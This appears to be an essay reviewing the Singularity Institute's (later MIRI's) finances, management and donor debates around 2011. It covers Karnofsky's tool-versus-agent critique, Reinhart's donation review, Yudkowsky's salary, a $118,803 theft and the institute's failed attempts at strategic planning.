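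Karnofsky was also now willing to judge the arguments themselves. After long discussions with SIAI's supporters, he had decided that his objections were not just a layman's misunderstandings. His best-known objection was that SIAI ignored the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". Both work out which action would best achieve some aim, but a tool shows the answer to its user and an agent carries it out. Google Maps, for example, is a tool because it suggests a route but doesn't drive the car. He thought very capable AI could work in the same way and would then be much safer. He saw an over 90% chance that SIAI's distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant or unimportant.

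Muehlhauser read a draft before Karnofsky's post appeared and generally agreed that its complaints were either correct, especially about the organization's past competence, or wrong for reasons SIAI had never clearly explained. Karnofsky counted this frankness in SIAI's favor. In July, Muehlhauser (2012) added in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* that SIAI's arguments were often vague, that it lacked impressive endorsements and that it published less productively than FHI.

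However, he defended SIAI's priorities. He argued that a Friendly AI team would need at least a few million dollars a year and some exceptional mathematicians who cared about the problem. SIAI had neither, so it had first built a movement through LessWrong, the Summit and Yudkowsky's popular writing. This is a reasonable explanation for the lack of a large research team, but not for SIAI's failure to write down its basic case clearly. Doing so would have needed much less money and helped to recruit the mathematicians. In the November 2011 discussion, when SIAI was eleven years old, Muehlhauser had described a new paper he co-wrote as the first, apart from Chalmers's work, to set out much of SIAI's key reasoning in a clear academic form.

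His reply about tools was stronger. He argued that a tool could also do great harm, so its designers would need the same expertise. He also argued that people would have strong incentives to turn tools into agents. Even if six teams were careful enough to build only tools, a seventh might build an agent. He was right about the incentives, since AI companies now compete to sell agents that carry out long tasks by themselves.

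### MIRI's later direction

SIAI turned to research at the end of 2012 and became MIRI soon afterwards, but secrecy later became an issue again. In a November 2018 research update, MIRI said it would keep most new results private unless it specifically decided to release them. Donors again had to trust the organization's own assessment of its work. In December 2020, MIRI reported that its main research effort of the previous few years had largely failed.

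In January 2024 MIRI announced that it was shifting its main effort to policy and public communication. It thought research on making AI safe was very unlikely to succeed in time, and it wanted governments to agree to halt the development of AI more capable than people. It still does some research, but its main work is again warning people about the problem, which is what Tallinn had valued most in 2011.

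## Why Reinhart gave, and the disputes over money and management

Reinhart could not judge SIAI's research, so he based his decision to donate largely on how it handled money. In *SIAI—An Examination* he listed four expectations he had held before reading its tax returns, and wrote that all four were wrong. He had thought, with little confidence, that SIAI was losing money, but it ran a deficit only in 2008, which he attributed to SIAI spending its surplus from 2007. He had also expected the Summit to lose money. He had guessed that Yudkowsky earned about $70,000, a programmer's salary reduced because he worked at a charity, but the returns showed a higher figure. And he had assumed that SIAI lived on small gifts from enthusiasts, when most of its money came from Peter Thiel and a few others.

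Only the first two surprises favored SIAI. Reinhart learned from them that it was solvent, and he concluded that most of a donation would go to "actual work", meaning salaries and programs such as the Visiting Fellows. But a charity can run a surplus for years without achieving anything, and salaries are useful only if the staff do useful work. Before reading the returns, Reinhart was already worried about existential risk and felt he should do more about it. A solvent charity with a tiny budget and no obvious waste could look like a good bet to someone with that worry, but other readers would find little in the returns to justify a donation.

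Reinhart ended the review intending to give more than he had pledged, though he still had to settle the amount with his wife. He went on to give far more than the $275 that fulfilled his pledge. MIRI's *Top Contributors*, last updated in April 2026, credits him with $50,050 in total. MIRI says it counts matching funds for its recent donors, so his total may include them too. He is listed among past contributors, which means that less than $500 of the total came in the last five years.

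One of his later gifts came during *MIRI's 2015 Winter Fundraiser* (2015). He commented that the year's output had impressed him "to the extent I am able to be a judge." He said that he lacked the expertise to evaluate the papers but noted how steadily MIRI was producing them, so more than four years after the review he was still relying partly on the quantity of research. He also thought MIRI's vocabulary for discussing AI safety had improved a great deal.

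### Giving in public

Reinhart wrote that donating and telling others about it was "far more valuable" than only donating. He asked supporters to let SIAI publish their names and to explain on LessWrong why they had given, so that other donors would "see that they aren't acting alone."

Reinhart drew on "Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate", an essay in which Yudkowsky complains that people who pride themselves on independent thinking are quick to voice objections but keep quiet when they agree. If a fundraising appeal draws ten public criticisms and a hundred private donations, everyone watching will think it has failed. Reinhart feared that this habit would keep SIAI from reaching its potential, since few people outside the community took its subject seriously. He also thought the community could make a real difference because SIAI's budget was so small.

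If people donate because they see others donating publicly, a long list of donors may reflect only a few independent judgments. Reinhart partly guarded against this by asking donors for their reasons, and he asked critics to write too. He thought existential risk was most likely to increase if "rational thinkers stay silent." Critics did write, in the comments on his post, where they argued about secrecy, salaries and a theft.

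SIAI was already trying to make donations more visible. Louie Helm, who had a SIAI email address and offered to coordinate volunteers, asked readers to join SIAI's page on Causes, a fundraising service that worked through Facebook. The page had raised $9,606.01, which made SIAI roughly the 350th most popular cause on the site, and Helm suggested that readers follow its rise through the rankings. Causes kept 4.75% of each gift, but one commenter still recommended it because friends would see the donation. Another commenter soon reported that the page had passed $10,000.

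### Reserves, large donors and the Bay Area

The Causes page could do little to reduce SIAI's dependence on large donors. Thiel, Brian Cartmell and Robert Zahra together gave $323,000 in 2007. By the staff's rough figures in Karnofsky, Thiel provided 36% to 50% of what SIAI raised in the year before February 2011. His $250,000 was about 26 times what the Causes page had raised in total.

Reinhart accepted that large donations were "a good thing to have" but wanted a broader donor base for stability. He also wanted SIAI to save enough to run for a year, so that it could get through a bad year or hire a good researcher who became available unexpectedly. He thought this would matter more as SIAI began competing for top programmers and academics. The staff had already told Karnofsky that a slight surplus was useful because they might meet "great people" they wanted to hire. If they disagreed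 with Reinhart, it was only about the size of the reserve.

At the end of the year, SIAI was still trying to diversify its funding. In *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far* (2011), it said it would apply for targeted grants and advertise a credit card that would benefit it. Large donors have nonetheless remained dominant. Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell and which Karnofsky went on to lead, is by far the biggest contributor on MIRI's list, with $15.9 million. Thousands of people have donated to MIRI over its history, but it has still relied on a few large donors.

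Reinhart also advised SIAI to consider moving to "a cheaper part of the planet." It could not pay its research fellows market rates, so he thought they should live where a modest salary went further. Carl Shulman replied that SIAI had reasons to stay near its collaborators and donors, and that travel had to be considered too. One commenter on the review suggested a compromise in which a full-time networker would stay in the San Francisco Bay Area and the theorists would move elsewhere. Another replied that working by email was more tedious than working face to face and that it would be a shame to split a good team. A third commenter proposed using Skype.

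Someone pointed out that GiveWell had moved to India for a while, but it was studying Indian charities, so it had a reason to be there besides the cost. SIAI had a reason to stay in the Bay Area, where Tallinn had gone to test its ideas before becoming a donor.

Shulman seems to have been right, judging by the staff's own estimates. Salaries and the Visiting Fellows program together came to about $406,000 a year. If a move had cut these costs by a third, SIAI would have saved around $135,000, a little over half of what Thiel gave in a year. Moving would have been a mistake if SIAI had lost one donor of that size as a result. Nobody in the discussion showed that this would have happened, but SIAI depended so heavily on a few relationships that it had good reason not to risk them.

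Reinhart's remaining suggestions were that the Institute itemize program costs and report more on the fellows' work. He expected many supporters to ask whether they should *continue* to donate, and thought they would need regular information to decide. Itemized costs would also have helped his own work, since the program section had led him to report mistakenly that Yudkowsky received a bonus.

### Yudkowsky's salary

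Some readers questioned Yudkowsky's pay even without the supposed bonus. The 2009 return listed his pay as $95,550. Yudkowsky said this overstated his annual salary because the payroll company had paid his first month's salary for 2010 in the 2009 tax year. If the figure covers 13 equal months, he earned exactly $7,350 a month, or $88,200 a year, and the round monthly amount fits his explanation.

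The staff had given Karnofsky a lower figure, $80,000. They may have just been rounding, or they may have taken the figure from the 2010 payroll. If SIAI paid January's salary early, that tax year would contain only 11 months of pay, or $80,850. Reinhart expected the 2010 return to be a month short, but he never published the update in which he would have checked.

Reinhart called the pay of $88,200 "slightly more" than he had expected, although it was 26% above his guess of $70,000. He defended it by comparing Yudkowsky with professional software developers, who he thought could earn a fair amount more in private industry. One commenter had seen no sign that Yudkowsky was an especially good programmer and thought Reinhart should at least have written "probably." Another said it was unfair to judge Yudkowsky by his current programming skills, since he had spent a decade on other work. A third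 said from experience that someone who knew some mathematics could easily earn as much at a bank or hedge fund without being a great programmer.

The comparison shows at most what Yudkowsky gave up by staying. Donors also needed to know what SIAI gained by paying him this much rather than less. Yudkowsky wrote that he was "on the critical path for our organizational mission." He argued that if SIAI paid him less, he would have to spend time and energy getting by, and future "intergalactic civilizations" would look back on the saving as incredibly stupid. One reader found this self-important, but another thanked him and called the explanation entirely reasonable.

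The argument is sensible if one accepts that Yudkowsky's work was important. An organization should not save a few thousand dollars by distracting the person it most depends on. This supports paying him enough that money no longer takes up his time, but neither he nor anyone else showed how much that was, so it does not justify $88,200 in particular. Luke Muehlhauser later used the same reasoning to defend a salary of $48,000 for 60-hour weeks, which he calculated as $15.38 an hour. Anna Salamon, another researcher, was making $36,000. People's needs differ, and SIAI may have valued their work differently, but the gap shows that the principle does little to determine what a salary should be.

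Some commenters were more worried that SIAI paid others too little. According to the returns, Michael Vassar, the president, earned about $52,000, which one commenter considered low for New York, San Francisco "or North Dakota, for that matter." Another said programmer friends advised against taking a job in San Francisco for less than $90,000. By that standard, Yudkowsky's salary was ordinary, and his colleagues were subsidizing SIAI by working for less.

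### The theft

SIAI's 2009 return also reported a theft of $118,803. Reinhart noted it in two sentences, saying it had lowered the year-end balance and that SIAI was seeking restitution through the courts. He did not mention it again when he judged SIAI's management, writing that SIAI seemed to manage its cash reserves well and that its financial position seemed sound.

The theft deserved more attention than that. It equaled almost 19% of SIAI's receipts for the year. ProPublica's figures for 2010 imply that SIAI began that year with net assets of about $170,000, so without the theft it might have had about $289,000. SIAI had just lost around 40% of the reserves that Reinhart was urging it to build up.

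Readers drew different lessons from the loss. One thought it was "totally embarrassing" that an organization devoted to protecting humanity had failed to protect itself from such a common risk. When someone asked how the two were connected, the critic replied that SIAI also promoted a general method of clear thinking that was supposed to help with everyday goals, and that a small charity that lost this much had probably made a mistake somewhere. The critic also suspected SIAI of withholding information to avoid embarrassment and asked for a copy of the civil complaint. After learning that the case was criminal, the critic instead asked for the police report and the accused contractor's contract.

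Another commenter worried that a thief might one day take dangerous AI research, since stealing code is not much harder than stealing money. The commenter thought that any group studying artificial general intelligence should have security as strict as in laboratories that handle the deadliest pathogens.

One reply agreed that a failure of internal controls is evidence of more failures to come, but pointed out that Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff kept their AI work separate from SIAI's other activities. People accused Yudkowsky of being too secretive about that work far more often than of not being secretive enough. Another commenter was at least 95% confident that SIAI had much stricter rules for code than for money. Strict rules for code would have been reassuring about a danger that was still remote, since SIAI was not yet building an AI, but they would not have reassured donors that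 their money was safe.

SIAI tightened its controls. According to a commenter familiar with the changes, board members could now inspect the bank accounts online at any time and reviewed the transactions at monthly meetings. SIAI had also chosen to press criminal charges instead of suing, to deter others. The board had changed a great deal and now consisted of three major recent donors plus Vassar and Yudkowsky. Donors therefore outnumbered staff three to two and had a strong personal interest in where the money went, which is an advantage of large donors that Reinhart did not consider.

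In a 2012 LessWrong discussion, someone who had been close to SIAI's staff said its earlier arrangements for financial oversight had been weak. SIAI shared its chief financial officer, an accountant, with two other nonprofits and paid about $33,000 a year for its part of her time. People informally expected her to notice and report anything suspicious, but she did not. SIAI was therefore already paying for financial oversight when the theft took place, but had not made sure it was being done. Reinhart could not have learned this from a tax return.

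### Could SIAI use more money?

Reinhart considered whether SIAI could make good use of more money only at the end of his review, after he had decided to donate. GiveWell calls this question "room for more funding", and it matters because even a well-run charity may have nothing useful to do with another donation. On John Salvatier's advice, Reinhart proposed asking SIAI's members how they would use new funds and where they were "only limited by a lack of cash."

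Less than three months earlier, Karnofsky had asked SIAI a similar question, whether substantially more money would lead to substantially more activity. The staff said they did not "have immediate plans for more funding." They mentioned some possibilities, such as better living and working space and Vassar's panel of experts, which might not end up as part of SIAI. A Friendly AI project would need far more money, but they did not yet have the team or the theory for it.

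Karnofsky took this to mean that SIAI was not yet asking GiveWell to recommend it to new donors. He was still unsure what to tell existing donors, and borrowed two terms from stock analysts: "hold" would mean that current donors should continue but others should not start, and "sell" would mean that nobody should give. Either rating would have meant that Reinhart, who had never donated before, should not give. In the comments on Reinhart's review, one reader linked to the interview and said it had made them less hopeful about SIAI.

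Even without plans to expand, SIAI could use more donations. It had less than a year's spending in the bank, so additional gifts could at least have gone into the reserve that Reinhart recommended. In 2011 its donations fell and it ran a small deficit, so gifts like his helped pay for its existing work. That is a reasonable use of a donation, but a donor should then care mostly about whether the existing programs were worth continuing. Reinhart had good evidence about the Summit's finances but very little about what any of the programs achieved.

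By December SIAI had more specific plans. It said in its end-of-year appeal that it would add skilled researchers to its Research Associates program and publish a well-researched case for reducing existential risk as the best use of charitable money. One reader who had just given $1,850 from an "altruism chip jar" still told others to be informed donors and recommended the GiveWell interview.

SIAI had found it hard to say what it would do with more money partly because it had no written strategy until August 2011. The person who described the accounting arrangements in 2012 also recalled several attempts to write all or part of a strategic plan, which together had taken between 400 and 1,800 hours. Each time, the people involved saw how slowly it was going and decided that the document would be finished too late to be worth the effort. They came away with a shared sense of how SIAI's projects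 might affect one another, but found it hard to explain to anyone else.

Others in the discussion were less forgiving and complained that SIAI had neglected basic practices it could have found in *Nonprofits for Dummies*, such as tracking expenses and asking its advisers for advice. The same insider replied that Salamon had read beginners' guides while running the Visiting Fellows program, but had chosen books about management and personal productivity because those were the weaknesses she knew about. The insider said nobody had thought to look up how to run a nonprofit.

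This account comes from one person's memory, and the range of hours is very wide. If it is roughly right, Reinhart's question about whether SIAI had "a game plan" was more apt than he could have known, because staff had spent months of work on planning and had little to show a donor who asked. The tax returns he reviewed recorded staff pay for that period, but not that staff had abandoned the plans.
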